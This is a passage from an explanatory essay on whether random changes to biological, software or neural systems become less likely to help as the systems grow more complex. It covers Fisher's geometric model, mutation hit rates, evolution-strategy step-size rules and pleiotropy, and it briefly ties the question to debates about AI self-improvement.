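# Do random modifications to complex systems become less likely to help as those systems grow?

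## What the question asks and how an answer is measured

A random modification is a change to a system that arises without regard to whether it will help. Biological mutations are the standard example, but random edits to a computer program and small random changes to a neural network's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) also count. Most such changes don't help. In 1930 Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of mathematical evolutionary theory, argued geometrically that improvements become rarer as organisms become more complex. Biologists have since tested versions of that prediction, and engineers and computer scientists have found similar patterns in technologies and software.

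The question also matters for forecasts of artificial intelligence, because some of them depend on AI systems improving themselves. If improvements get scarcer as a system gets more complex, self-improvement might slow down or stall. The link is indirect, because an AI system that rewrites its own code mostly makes directed modifications, meaning changes that an engineer, a calculation or the AI model itself predicts will help. Results about random changes may or may not carry over to directed ones.

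### The question in the debate about AI

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", with each generation building a cleverer successor. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky (2013) recast this as a question about returns, meaning how much a system gains when it uses its improved abilities to improve itself further.

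One answer the report considers is the "intelligence fizzle". Most search spaces are enormous and the easy improvements are found first, so *w* units of work might produce only log(*w*) units of improvement. Reinvesting that improvement would then add almost nothing. With a million units of work and natural logarithms, the first round yields about 13.8 units of improvement, and adding those 13.8 units to the work raises total improvement by roughly one hundred-thousandth of a unit.

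Yudkowsky rejected the fizzle partly because the brains of human ancestors grew at a steady or slightly increasing rate over millions of years. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that better brains became much harder for natural selection to find.

The LessWrong forum post *The greater a technology’s complexity, the more slowly it improves?* approached the question from engineering. It reported a study by researchers at MIT and elsewhere and asked whether the pattern in its title also holds for intelligence applied to itself. The post quoted the economist Robin Hanson, who likened minds to cities because both have so many interdependent parts that gradual improvement works better than grand redesign. One commenter objected that technologies slow down because the same human brains face ever harder problems, whereas a self-improving AI gets a bigger brain as the problem grows, but the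 reply was that enlarging the brain is itself the complicated problem.

*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009), the study behind the post, presents a mathematical model of random trial and error. It uses "complexity" in a narrower sense than the post's title suggests. In the model, the long-run pace of improvement depends on how many parts each change disturbs, not on the total number of parts. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen uses the word in another sense in his "complexity brake", which is quoted in *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the Interconnects newsletter. Allen holds that the further science gets towards understanding intelligence, the harder the next step becomes. His sense concerns how much of the work remains, regardless of the number of parts.

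### Three ways for a system to grow

"Grow" can mean at least three things. A system may gain independent traits, which are separate ways it can do well or badly. Biologists call the number of these traits the dimension, *n*. Fisher's model deals with this kind of growth, and in it the share of mutations that are beneficial falls as *n* rises. Alternatively, a system's parts may come to depend more on each other, so that changing one alters how well others work. Or the system may get better at its task, which leaves less room for further improvement.

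None of these implies the others. For example, adding a dozen self-contained reports to a payroll program gives it more traits but hardly any more dependence. If a programmer then rewrites the reports to draw on one shared table, dependence increases while the number of reports stays the same. Tuning the code to run twice as fast doesn't have to add traits or dependence, but it uses up some of the easy gains.

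In organisms, too, fitness, gene number and complexity do not always increase together. Richard Lenski and Michael Travisano grew the bacterium *E. coli* for 10,000 generations in a constant environment where glucose was scarce. Fitness rose steeply and then flattened, but the organisms were still single-celled bacteria at the end. *The emergence of complexity and restricted pleiotropy in adapting networks* gives the example of the multicellular alga *Volvox carteri*, which has the same number of genes as its single-celled relative *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii*. A gene count would therefore miss the step to many cells, which biologists consider one of the major increases in complexity. Such mismatches make it hard to compare species, and *Gene-level complexity explains genome-wide variation in the distribution of fitness effects* suggests that the difficulty of defining complexity for a whole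 organism may explain some of the departures from theory in earlier comparisons.

Complexity can also mean computational complexity, which is how fast the computing time for a problem rises with the size of the problem. The writer Ramez Naam used this idea to argue against an intelligence explosion. If the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, he argued, an AI twice as intelligent as its makers could design only a mind about 1.4 times as intelligent as they are, or 70% as intelligent as itself. *Complexity no Bar to AI* replies that such scaling laws often describe exact solutions to worst cases, while real designers can settle for approximations or buy more computing power. This dispute is about how hard a problem is to solve, not how often a random change to an existing system helps.

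### Mutation, selection and the hit rate

A mutation is a change in an organism's genetic sequence, often a copying error. It is random in the sense that it does not arise because the organism needs it, though some kinds of mutation are much more common than others. Selection is the process by which variants that leave more surviving offspring become more common. Fitness is the quantity that selection raises. In biology, fitness means expected reproductive success, and Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026), in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, describe a family of ways to make this precise. The simplest is the expected number of surviving offspring. In a population of constant size, an ordinary individual then has fitness 1 (counting one parent per offspring), and a carrier of a mutation with a 3% advantage has fitness 1.03. For a program or a neural network, the score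 on some test serves as fitness.

Biologists use the distribution of fitness effects to describe how often new mutations are harmful, neutral or beneficial, and by how much. Laboratories can now measure hundreds of thousands of gene variants in parallel. Li, Majic and Westmann (2026) review that work in *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* and report that most single mutations are neutral or slightly harmful and only a small fraction are beneficial. Because the beneficial mutations are in a thin tail of the distribution, a small shift in the average effect can greatly change their number.

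The hit rate is the share of attempted modifications that improve the system's measured performance. For bacteria, *Unpredictable repeatability in molecular evolution* (2022) cites surveys that found a hit rate of around 1% for mutations across the whole genome, and one experiment in which 3.4% of single-letter changes to an antibiotic-resistance gene increased resistance to the drug cefotaxime. The *E. coli* genome has about 4.6 million letters, so even a 1% hit rate would mean tens of thousands of possible single-letter improvements.

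A hit rate depends on the system, the task and the source of the changes. A mutation that helps against an antibiotic may do nothing without one. Li and colleagues describe an experiment that altered the DNA-copying machinery of *E. coli* and so changed which mutations were common. Strains that exaggerated the bacterium's usual bias had up to ten times fewer beneficial mutations. More of their mutations were of kinds that their ancestors had already sampled, so fewer beneficial ones were left to find. The strains had not become more complex in any of the three senses.

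### From hit rate to speed of improvement

A low hit rate need not mean slow progress. The speed of improvement is a product of four factors:

improvement per unit time = trials per unit time × hit rate × chance that an improvement survives × average gain

The average here is taken over only the improvements that are kept. Suppose a laboratory tries 1,000 random changes a day to a piece of software, and 1% of them help. Its tests are noisy, so it recognises and keeps only half of the helpful changes, which add an average of 0.2 points each to a score. The software gains 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 1 point a day. If the share of changes that help falls tenfold, to 0.1%, the gain falls to 0.1 points a day. If the laboratory then runs 10,000 trials a day, the gain returns to 1 point, and someone watching only the score would not notice that helpful changes had become rarer.

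The biological version is older. *Fisher's geometric model and the cost of complexity* (2021), a set of notes on work by the geneticist H. A. Orr, derives the same product for an evolving population. McCandlish and Stoltzfus (2014), in *Modeling Evolution Using the Probability of Fixation*, trace the general method of multiplying the rate at which new mutations appear by the chance that each one spreads to the whole population. In a population of *N* individuals with two copies of each gene, beneficial mutations that arise at rate *u* per gene set appear 2*Nu* times a generation. If each has an advantage *s*, it takes over with a probability of about 2*s*, so about 4*Nus* of them take over per generation. With 10,000 individuals, a beneficial mutation in one gene set out of 100,000, and an advantage of 1%, one mutation takes over every 250 generations on average, or every 125 if the population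 doubles.

The factor 2*s* marks a large difference between evolution and engineering. An engineer with a reliable test can keep nearly every improvement, however small, but a mutation with a 3% advantage has only about a 6% chance of establishing itself. Otherwise, its few early carriers happen to leave no lasting line of descendants, and the improvement is lost. Halving the advantage of every beneficial mutation halves both its chance of survival and the gain if it survives, which cuts the rate of improvement to a quarter.

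More trials do not always fully compensate, either. The simple product assumes that improvements do not interfere with each other, for instance because each one spreads or disappears before the next arrives. But in a large population of bacteria, several beneficial mutations may be spreading at once in different individuals. *The Accumulation of Beneficial Mutations and Convergence to a Poisson Process* (2024) discusses this situation, which biologists call clonal interference. Without sex to combine the mutations, their carriers compete and some improvements are lost, so a tenfold increase in trials produces less than a tenfold increase in progress.

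Once the four factors are separated, the argument from ancestral brains looks more limited. The fossils record something like the left-hand side, total improvement over time. That total could have stayed steady while the share of mutations that helped fell, if selection for intelligence grew stronger, which Yudkowsky grants very likely happened. The report gives a good reason to think the average gain did not become tiny, since nearly all the mutations would then have died out and brain evolution would have almost stopped. But this does not measure the share of mutations that helped brains.

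### The record-breaking baseline

Hit rates also fall in systems that gain no traits and no dependence between parts. The simplest case is a search that draws candidates independently from one fixed distribution of scores and keeps the best so far. After *k* draws, each is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance that the latest draw beats all earlier ones is 1/*k*. This holds for any distribution in which ties do not occur. Krug and Jain use this symmetry argument in *Breaking records in the evolutionary race* to connect evolution with the mathematics of records.

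Adding up the chances gives the expected number of records in *k* draws, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*k*, which is close to ln *k* + 0.577. The first draw counts as a record by convention.

| Draws so far | Expected records | Chance that the latest draw is a record |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 10% |
| 100 | 5.2 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 9.8 | 0.01% |
| 1,000,000 | 14.4 | 0.0001% |

The first hundred draws produce about five records, and the next 9,900 produce fewer than five more. The share of draws that set a record drops a hundredfold only because the score to beat has risen.

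McNerney and colleagues consider a single part whose cost is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A new draw has a 1% chance of beating a cost of 0.01, and in general the hit rate equals the lowest cost so far. After *t* draws that cost averages 1/(1 + *t*), so after 99 draws the hit rate averages 0.01.

Real populations can look a lot like this. Schinazi (2018), in *Can evolution paths be explained by chance alone?*, simulated a population in which 2% of births produced a mutant with a newly drawn random fitness. Three runs of a million births, each with about 20,000 mutants, had 11, 11 and 7 upward jumps, where the formula gives 10.5. Fitness rose steeply at first, then more slowly, with longer and longer plateaus between jumps, as it did in Lenski and Travisano's bacteria. Sibani, Brandt and Alstrøm, in *Evolution and extinction dynamics in rugged fitness landscapes*, replotted the fitness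 of one of those bacterial populations against the logarithm of time. The result was roughly a straight line, as record-breaking predicts if each record brings a similar gain.

The resemblance is weak evidence that bacteria evolve by independent draws. A mutant bacterium inherits almost all of its parent's genome, so its fitness is usually close to its parent's. Many other processes also produce a curve that rises and flattens. But the resemblance does mean that a cost of complexity isn't needed to explain the flattening.

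Two of the factors in the product change the baseline in opposite directions. If improvements can die out by chance, as in *Evolution in random fitness landscapes* (2007), the population misses some of its records and completes fewer steps than the formula gives. If the number of candidates grows from round to round, records stay common. Krug and Jain show that the chance of a record in a new batch equals that batch's share of all candidates so far, so a search that doubles its running total every round has an even chance of a new record each time, indefinitely. (Mathematicians first worked out this version to ask whether growing populations explain how often athletes break Olympic records. They concluded that growth alone was not enough.)

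A falling hit rate alone therefore does not show that complexity makes improvement harder. The 1/*k* rule is a benchmark only for independent draws, and small changes to an existing design follow other rules. A fair test of small changes compares a simpler and a more complex system that have equal room to improve and receive changes from the same kind of source.

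## Why a random step in many dimensions rarely helps

The usual starting point for small changes to an existing design is Fisher's geometric model, which he outlined in his 1930 book *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection*. Biologists seldom used it before the 1990s (Tenaillon 2014, *The Utility of Fisher's Geometric Model in Evolutionary Genetics*). The model relates the hit rate to two of the three kinds of growth: the number of traits and the room left for improvement.

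### A point, an optimum and a step

The model treats an organism as a point in a space with *n* dimensions, one for each trait. The traits have to be independent, so if longer arms always come with longer legs, limb length counts as a single trait. Tenaillon counts only the traits that natural selection acts on in the organism's current environment, so *n* can change when the environment does.

The optimum is the point that represents the single best combination of traits. The organism's fitness depends only on its distance *z* from the optimum. In a common version of the model, fitness as a fraction of the maximum is e^(−*z*²/2), so an organism at a distance of 0.5 has about 88% of the maximum.

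A mutation moves the organism a distance *r* in a random direction. All better positions lie inside a sphere centred on the optimum, with the organism on its surface. The mutation helps if it moves the organism inside the sphere.

In three dimensions, the chance that a random step of length *r* helps is exactly ½(1 − *r*/2*z*), where 2*z* is the diameter of the sphere. A step one tenth as long as the diameter helps 45% of the time. A minute step helps almost half the time, because the sphere's surface is nearly flat at that scale and about half of all directions lead inside. A step longer than the diameter always lands outside the sphere, so it never helps. Fisher compared this to adjusting a microscope that is already in focus. A large random shift of one lens will almost certainly blur the image, but a shift much smaller than the finest adjustment the user would make has a nearly even chance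 of sharpening it.

When there are many traits, the hit rate is approximately

P = 1 − Φ(*r*√*n* / 2*z*)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Simulations in *Fisher’s geometric model and the cost of complexity* show that the bell curve is a very good approximation from about ten traits upwards. If the step is again one tenth of the diameter, the hit rate is about 0.38 with 10 traits, 0.16 with 100 and 0.0008 with 1,000. The step has the same length in all three cases and the organism is equally far from its optimum, but with 1,000 traits only about one mutation in 1,300 is an improvement.

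### Why the square root appears

Any step has one part along the line to the optimum and one part sideways. The sideways part always does harm because moving sideways from the surface of a sphere centered on the optimum leads outside it. In many dimensions, a random step is almost entirely sideways. By Pythagoras's theorem, the sideways part of a step of length *r* then adds about *r*²/(2*z*) to an organism's distance *z* from the optimum. For a distance of 1 and a step of length 0.2, the increase is about 0.02.

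To make up for this, the part of the step along the line has to point towards the optimum and be longer than 0.02. But that line is only one of *n* perpendicular directions. The squares of the step's components in all *n* directions add up to *r*², and no direction is favoured, so each component has an average square of *r*²/*n* and a typical size of *r*/√*n*. That is about 0.063 with 10 traits, 0.02 with 100 and 0.0063 with 1,000. A step therefore helps only if its forward part is larger than the typical size with 100 traits, or more than three times the typical size with 1,000. Dividing the penalty by the typical size gives *x* = *r*√*n*/(2*z*), the quantity in Fisher's formula.

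### Less room has the same effect as more traits

The ratio *x* also rises as the organism gets closer to its optimum. Halving the distance *z* doubles *x*, and so does quadrupling *n*. If an organism has 100 traits and its mutations have length 0.2, 16% of them help at a distance of 1 from the optimum, but only 2.3% help at 0.5. None can help at 0.1, because the step is then as long as the diameter of the sphere. Fisher also concluded that the better adapted an organism is, the less likely a change of a given size is to improve it.

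Even within the model, a low hit rate could therefore come from either a complex organism or a simple one that is close to its optimum.

The remaining kind of growth, in dependence between parts, works differently. In the usual extension of the model to several mutations, their effects on the traits add up. Hwang, Park and Krug (2016), in *Genotypic complexity of Fisher's geometric model*, explain that mutations can still interfere with each other. For example, two mutations that each help alone may overshoot the optimum together. But they calculate that one random mutation becomes less likely to switch another's effect between helpful and harmful as the number of traits, *n*, rises. They also find that an organism with a single trait can have many separate fitness peaks, and warn that calling *n* "complexity" can mislead.

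### Shorter steps and their price

The hit rate *P* stays the same as *n* grows if steps shrink in proportion to 1/√*n*, because *r*√*n* then stays constant. For example, a system with 100 times as many traits has the same hit rate if its random changes are a tenth as long.

However, shorter steps bring a smaller gain from each success. The forward part of a step is typically *r*/√*n*, so if *r* shrinks as 1/√*n*, the forward part shrinks as 1/*n*. The table compares a step of fixed length with the step that gives the most progress per trial, for a system at distance 1 from its optimum. The gain is the average reduction in that distance, counting failed trials as zero and assuming the system keeps every improvement.

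| Traits | Hit rate, step of 0.2 | Gain per trial, step of 0.2 | Length of best step | Hit rate, best step | Gain per trial, best step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 1.6% | 0.39 | 27% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 16% | 0.17% | 0.12 | 27% | 0.20% |
| 1,000 | 0.08% | 0.00013% | 0.039 | 27% | 0.020% |

With 1,000 traits, the shorter step makes progress about 150 times as fast as the fixed one, but still 100 times slower than the best step for 10 traits. If the system keeps adjusting its steps as it gets closer to the optimum, it needs about 340 trials to halve its distance from the optimum with 100 traits and about 3,400 with 1,000.

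Some systems cannot take arbitrarily short steps. DNA and computer programs are strings of symbols, so the smallest possible change is to one symbol. Suppose a gene of 1,000 letters differs from the best possible version in 10 places. A random change to one letter hits one of those places 1% of the time and then picks the right letter out of three alternatives a third of the time, so its chance of helping is about 0.3%, far below a half. *Analysis and Optimization of Probabilities of Beneficial Mutation and Crossover Recombination* (2025) describes work that extends Fisher's argument to strings of any length and alphabet. That work found that the best mutation rate falls as fitness rises in landscapes where fitness increases steadily towards the optimum.

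### Rechenberg's one-fifth rule

Engineers faced the same geometric problem in the 1960s. *Evolution strategies* (Beyer and Schwefel, 2002) describes how students at the Technical University of Berlin improved physical objects by random trial, starting in 1964 with a jointed plate in a stream of turbulent air. They changed all the variables at once, mostly by small random amounts, and kept the new version if it was no worse than the old one.

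One of the students, Ingo Rechenberg, analysed the method in a 1971 dissertation. His first test case was a "sphere", a problem in which the score depends only on the distance to the optimum, as in Fisher's model. He found that progress per trial was inversely proportional to the number of variables, which is the 1/*n* scaling in the table. *Evolution Strategies under the 1/5 Success Rule* (Agapie, 2022) gives a formula for the chance of success on this problem that is the same as Fisher's, but in different symbols.

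Rechenberg's second test case was a long corridor. In both cases the best step length succeeded about one time in five, however many variables there were. This gave him a practical rule, because a searcher can always count successes but seldom knows the distance to the optimum. In the version Agapie describes, the searcher checks the success rate after every *n* trials, doubles the step length if more than a fifth succeeded, and halves it if fewer did. *Drift Theory in Continuous Search Spaces* (Akimoto, Auger and Glasmachers, 2018) analyses a version that adjusts after every trial. A success multiplies the step length by some factor, and a failure divides it by the fourth root of that factor. One success then cancels four failures, so the step length settles where one trial in five succeeds.

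The rule sets a target success rate of only a fifth because tiny steps, which succeed almost half the time, make very little progress. On the sphere, the highest average progress per trial is 0.202 × *z*/*n*, at a success rate of 27%. At a success rate of 20%, the average is 0.188 × *z*/*n*, which is 93% of the best. The same target also suits the corridor.

Because the rule holds the hit rate steady, a search that follows it succeeds about a fifth of the time with either ten variables or ten thousand. Complexity still slows improvement by reducing the average gain per success, which the hit rate doesn't measure.

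Choosing a better step length does not solve this problem. Akimoto and colleagues consider a searcher who draws a random direction and then moves the ideal distance along it. With *n* variables, each trial reduces the logarithm of the distance to the optimum by at most 1/*n* on average, or roughly 0.1% of the remaining distance when there are 1,000 variables. That is at most about five times the rate of a well-tuned ordinary search. Progress is slow because the searcher does not know the direction to the optimum. A searcher who did know it could reach the optimum in a single step, whatever the value of *n*.

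### Improvements that die out by chance

Fisher used his geometric model, in which the smallest mutations are the most likely to be beneficial, to argue that adaptation proceeds by very small changes. But a beneficial mutation's chance of taking over a population is only about twice its advantage, so the smallest ones are also the most likely to be lost. As Tenaillon explains, the geneticist Motoo Kimura showed in 1983 that most small beneficial mutations die out by chance and that mutations of intermediate size contribute most to adaptation. H. A. Orr later followed whole sequences of successful mutations in the model and found that they include some large ones, with sizes that roughly follow an exponential distribution.

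In 2000 Orr combined Fisher's geometry with Kimura's correction to work out how fast a population adapts. The derivation in *Fisher’s geometric model and the cost of complexity* arrives at

reduction in distance per mutation ≈ (2*r*²/*n*) × M(*x*) × *z*

where M(*x*) is a quantity that falls as *x* rises. The factor *r*²/*n* is there because the forward part of a step, typically *r*/√*n*, counts twice: it affects both the mutation's chance of survival and the gain if it survives. M(*x*) includes the hit rate. Since *x* grows with √*n*, M(*x*) falls as traits are added, and adaptation therefore slows at least as fast as 1/*n*.

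Tenaillon calls the result a triple cost of complexity, because fewer mutations help, fewer of the helpful ones survive, and those that survive help less. Together, these effects can slow adaptation far more than the drop in the share of helpful mutations would alone. For a population at distance 1 from the optimum with mutations of length 0.2, going from 10 traits to 100 cuts that share from 38% to 16%, a factor of 2.4, but slows adaptation by a factor of about 39 according to Orr's formula.

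Shortening the steps is also a worse trade-off for a population than for an engineer. If *r* shrinks as 1/√*n*, M(*x*) stays constant but *r*²/*n* falls as 1/*n*². In the formula, adaptation is fastest when *x* is between 0.9 and 0.95, where about 18% of mutations help. The best mutation size for a population is therefore larger than the best step size for an engineer.

Orr assumed that there is no clonal interference and that harmful mutations never spread. In a finite population, though, slightly harmful mutations sometimes take over by chance. Tenaillon describes how the population then stops short of the optimum, at the point where harmful and helpful replacements balance. With the fitness function used here, a population of *N* with *n* traits loses about *n*/(4*N*) of its fitness at that point. A population of 1,000 would lose about 0.25% with 10 traits and 2.5% with 100. In this model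 the loss doesn't depend on the size of the mutations. Whether real populations reach such a balance is still debated.

### What the model assumes

All of these results depend on simplifications. *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* (2026) lists two: there is a single best combination of traits, and a given mutation always shifts the traits by the same amount in the same direction. The first can fail even in a constant environment. *The geometry of evolutionary conflict* considers two parties with different optima for one trait. Their conflict also keeps the other traits away from their optima, even though these are the same for both parties. The average error in each trait stays about the same as traits are added, so the total distance from the optimum grows roughly as √*n*. An organism with 100 traits would end up about five times as far from the optimum as one with 4.

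Fisher's model also assumes that every mutation affects every trait (universal pleiotropy), although there is evidence against this. The assumption makes *n* a property of the whole organism, whereas *Gene-level complexity explains genome-wide variation in the distribution of fitness effects* measures complexity gene by gene.

Another assumption is that no direction is special for mutation or selection, but real traits differ in how much they matter. *Convergence Rate of the (1+1)-Evolution Strategy with Success-Based Step-Size Adaptation* (Morinaga, 2021) proves a speed guarantee for random search on problems where the score falls more steeply in some directions than in others. The guaranteed rate depends on the smallest steepness divided by the sum of all of them. If 100 directions are equally steep, as on the sphere, this ratio is 1/100. If half of them are ten times as steep as the rest,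 it is 1/550. The speed therefore depends on more than the number of traits, and for a given number the guarantee is best on the sphere. However, the guarantee is for the approach to the exact optimum, which the traits that matter least slow the most.

The assumption about step length may affect the hit rate most. Fisher kept the total length *r* the same for every *n*, so a mutation shifts each trait by less in a more complex organism. The alternative is to keep the typical shift per trait the same, so that the total length grows as √*n*. Hwang and colleagues write that this alternative appears to have more empirical support. It makes the hit rate fall faster as *n* grows, because *x* then grows in proportion to *n* rather than √*n*. For example, a mutation whose length is one tenth of the sphere's diameter with 10 traits is almost a third of the diameter with 100. The hit rate with 100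 traits is then below one in a thousand, compared with 16% if the total length stays fixed, as Fisher assumed.

### When the optimum moves

Most organisms live in changing environments, so their best combination of traits changes too. In *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum*, Matuszewski, Hermisson and Kopp (2014) studied a population that follows an optimum moving at a steady speed. They found that more complex organisms adapt in larger steps under these conditions, whereas Orr had found that they adapt in smaller steps when the optimum is fixed.

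Complex organisms take larger steps because beneficial mutations are rarer for them, and the optimum moves further away during the longer wait. This raises *z* in Fisher's formula and lowers *x*, so larger mutations start to help, even if they disturb other traits. Mutations that spread later often repair this damage instead of bringing the organism closer to the optimum, so complexity affects step size most at the first step and less over a long series. Total mutation size also grows with *n* in this model, but the researchers attribute the larger steps mainly to the longer wait.

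Complexity remains a disadvantage even when steps are larger. In simulations that tracked every individual in a population of up to about 1,000, populations with more traits went extinct sooner and could only survive slower changes in the optimum. A moving optimum also makes the share of mutations that help harder to interpret, since a complex organism can have many beneficial mutations available simply because it has fallen far behind.

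## How many traits one mutation changes

Pleiotropy is the effect of one mutation on several traits. Mutations that cause cystic fibrosis, for example, damage the lungs and also make men infertile. Fisher's model assumes that every mutation affects every trait, but in real organisms the number of traits affected varies.

How much complexity slows adaptation depends on pleiotropy, the number of traits one mutation changes. If most mutations in an organism with 100 traits changed only five of them, leaving the other 95 undisturbed, the organism might adapt almost as easily as one with five traits.

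### How much modules help

Welch and Waxman (2003), in *Modularity and the Cost of Complexity*, tested this idea by changing Fisher's model so that each mutation affects only one group of traits, or module. They concluded that modules reduce the cost of complexity only to a limited extent. According to the blogger senecio7's reading notes on the paper (2012), the rate of adaptation still falls at least as fast as 1/*n*, where *n* is the total number of traits.

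Modules don't change the share of mutations that help if all of an organism's traits are equally far from their best values. Suppose such an organism has 100 traits in ten modules of ten and is at distance 1 from its optimum, and each mutation has length 0.2 and hits one module at random. Each mutation disturbs a tenth as many traits as it would without modules, but the module it hits also has less room to improve than the whole organism does. In Fisher's formula these two effects cancel exactly, so about 16% of mutations help with or without modules.

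Modules are useful when all the traits that need to change are in one of them, such as the traits for coping with heat when the climate warms. Then 38% of the mutations in that module help. However, nine out of ten mutations land in other modules, where they can only do harm, so only 3.8% of all mutations help, a lower share than without modules. The population still adapts about four times as fast, according to Orr's formula, because each helpful mutation brings a larger advantage.

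Even in this favourable case, the organism adapts ten times more slowly than one with only ten traits, compared with 39 times more slowly without modules. The tenfold slowdown comes from mutations that miss the module, and the organism could only make up for it by producing ten times as many mutations.

Modules can also slow adaptation, according to senecio7's notes. For example, if all 100 traits need to improve and each mutation shifts every trait it affects by the same tiny amount, a mutation confined to ten traits makes only about a tenth as much progress as one that affects all 100.

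### Counting the traits that a gene affects

In 2010 Wang, Liao and Zhang used five large datasets to count how many traits individual genes affect. *Patterns and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy* (Zhang, 2023) reviews their results and later work. For most of the datasets, researchers had deleted or disabled genes one at a time and recorded what changed. Researchers studying nematodes suppressed genes with RNA instead, and one of the yeast datasets came from a database of known gene functions.

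| Organism | Traits examined | Median number affected by a gene | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast | 279 features of cell shape | 7 | 2.5% |
| Yeast | growth in 22 environments | 2 | 9% |
| Yeast | 120 physiological functions | 1 | 0.8% |
| Nematode | 44 traits of the early embryo | 4 | 9% |
| Mouse | 308 traits of form and physiology | 6 | 1.9% |

In all five datasets, most genes affected a few traits and a few genes affected many. The effects were also strongly modular. To test this, the researchers linked each gene to every trait it affected in a network, then rewired the links at random while keeping the number of links for each gene and each trait the same. The real networks were more modular than the rewired ones by dozens of standard deviations.

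Studies of natural genetic differences give similar figures. In mice bred for large or small bodies, a typical stretch of DNA that affected the skeleton changed 6 of 70 skeletal traits. Among single-letter DNA variants that affected at least one of the 558 human traits in a survey, a typical variant affected two.

The most serious weakness of these counts is that they miss small effects. Zhang gives the example of a trait for which a 1% change alters fitness by 0.1%. In a population with an effective size of a million, natural selection can act on a change as small as 0.001% in that trait, which almost no measurement could detect. Conversely, a measurable change in an unimportant trait may affect fitness too little to matter. A gene found to affect 7 of 279 measured traits could therefore affect many more, or it could affect fewer than 7 in ways that matter to fitness.

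Traits are also hard to define. A tree's height and twice its height are one trait, but researchers could reasonably disagree about whether the lengths of a person's left arm and left leg are one trait or two. *Extent and context dependence of pleiotropy*, a 2020 study of yeast, approached this problem by comparing genetically identical cells, measuring thousands of correlations between pairs of traits across hundreds of thousands of cells. If two features vary together even among identical cells, a mutation that changes one will tend to change the other, and counting both overstates how many traits the mutation changes. The study found many such pairs, but also many in which a genetic difference linked features that otherwise vary separately.

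Deleting a gene removes everything it does, while an ordinary mutation may only weaken one of its functions. Deletion experiments may therefore overestimate how many traits a typical mutation changes. Mapping natural genetic differences can lead to the same error, because a stretch of DNA that seems to affect six traits may contain several mutations that affect one or two each.

Some theorists still assume universal pleiotropy, meaning that every mutation affects every trait at least slightly. Zhang considers this unscientific because no experiment could refute it. Whenever a study finds no effect, a defender can say the measurement was not sensitive enough. But the cost of complexity does not require universal pleiotropy. Zhang notes that if mutations affect the same small share of traits in simple and complex species, Orr's formula still predicts a cost, though a smaller one.

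### Larger effects on each trait

Wang and colleagues also measured how the total size of a mutation's effects rises with the number of traits it affects. They described the relationship as

*T* = *a* × *n*^*b*

where *T* is the total effect (the length of the step in Fisher's model), *n* is now the number of traits affected, and *a* and *b* are constants. Orr, like Fisher, assumed a fixed total, which means that *b* is 0. The alternative, a fixed shift per trait, means that *b* is 0.5.

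For the shapes of yeast cells, *b* was about 0.60. At that value, the shift per trait grows in proportion to *n*^0.1, so a deletion that affects 100 traits shifts each one about 26% more than a deletion that affects ten. In a later study of the plant *Arabidopsis thaliana*, *b* was 0.72.

An exponent *b* above 0.5 changes how the number of traits affects the speed of adaptation. In Orr's formula, that speed depends on *T*²/*n* multiplied by a factor that falls as mutations become more disruptive. If *b* is 0.6, *T*²/*n* grows as *n*^0.2, so adding traits speeds up adaptation at first because each successful mutation brings a larger gain. Adaptation is fastest at an intermediate number of traits, beyond which the disruption outweighs the larger gains.

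The table applies Orr's formula to an organism at distance 1 from its optimum, with mutations that have a length of 0.02 when they affect ten traits. Speeds are relative to the speed with ten traits.

| Traits affected | Speed, *b* = 0 | Speed, *b* = 0.5 | Speed, *b* = 0.6 | Hit rate, *b* = 0 | Hit rate, *b* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 49% | 49% |
| 30 | 32% | 90% | 110% | 48% | 46% |
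| 100 | 9% | 62% | 84% | 46% | 35% |
| 300 | 3% | 18% | 14% | 43% | 9% |

With an exponent of 0.6, adaptation is fastest at about 31 traits. But the hit rate falls as traits are added, even below 31, and it falls faster than under Orr's assumption. The result from Wang and colleagues is therefore an argument against a high cost of complexity, but it doesn't suggest that random changes are more likely to help complex organisms.

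The position of the peak also depends on the size of mutations and the distance to the optimum. Zhang finds it intriguing that the number of traits at the peak is highest when *b* is between 0.56 and 0.79, a range that includes the values for yeast and *Arabidopsis*. But we can't tell from the exponent alone whether a given species is below its peak, where more traits would help, or above it.

The yeast exponent comes from comparing genes within one species that differ in how many traits they affect. Applying it to the complexity of whole organisms requires assuming that mutations in species with more traits follow the same curve, and the yeast data can't show whether they do.

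The exponent may be partly a product of the detection limit. Suppose that every mutation affects all 279 yeast traits, with effects that follow a bell curve centred on zero, and that the curve is wider for some mutations than for others. If the standard deviation of a mutation's effects is half the smallest detectable effect, the mutation will seem to affect about 13 traits. If the standard deviation equals the smallest detectable effect, it will seem to affect about 89. The second mutation's detected effects will also be larger on average. Calculating each mutation's total effect from its detected effects alone, and then comparing the two mutations, gives an apparent exponent of about 0.65, although both affect every trait.

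The yeast data have some of these features. Zhang reports that, for most deletions, the effects roughly follow a bell curve centred near zero, and that deletions with wider curves have significant effects on more traits. This makes the exponent weaker evidence that pleiotropy is limited in the way the counts suggest, though it doesn't prove that the exponent is an artefact.

An earlier study of mouse skeletons had also found an exponent above 0.5. According to notes by senecio7 (2011), Hermisson and McGregor raised a different objection to this study in 2008: some of its DNA regions could contain several mutations, which together would look like a single mutation with many large effects. The mouse researchers acknowledged that this could reconcile their data with a constant effect per trait.

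### Correlated traits and the effective dimension

Even if mutations affect many traits, those traits may not be independent. In *A General Multivariate Extension of Fisher's Geometrical Model*, Martin and Lenormand (2006) modeled traits that vary together and differ in importance. They found that mutations then have the same spread of fitness effects as in an organism with far fewer independent traits. That smaller number of traits is called the effective dimension.

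The full derivation is in Martin (2005), in *Dynamique de l'adaptation*, a doctoral thesis that includes the paper. It replaces the original traits with combinations of traits that mutation and selection affect independently. Each combination has a weight, which is large if mutations change that combination a lot and selection on it is strong. The effective dimension is

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + CV²)

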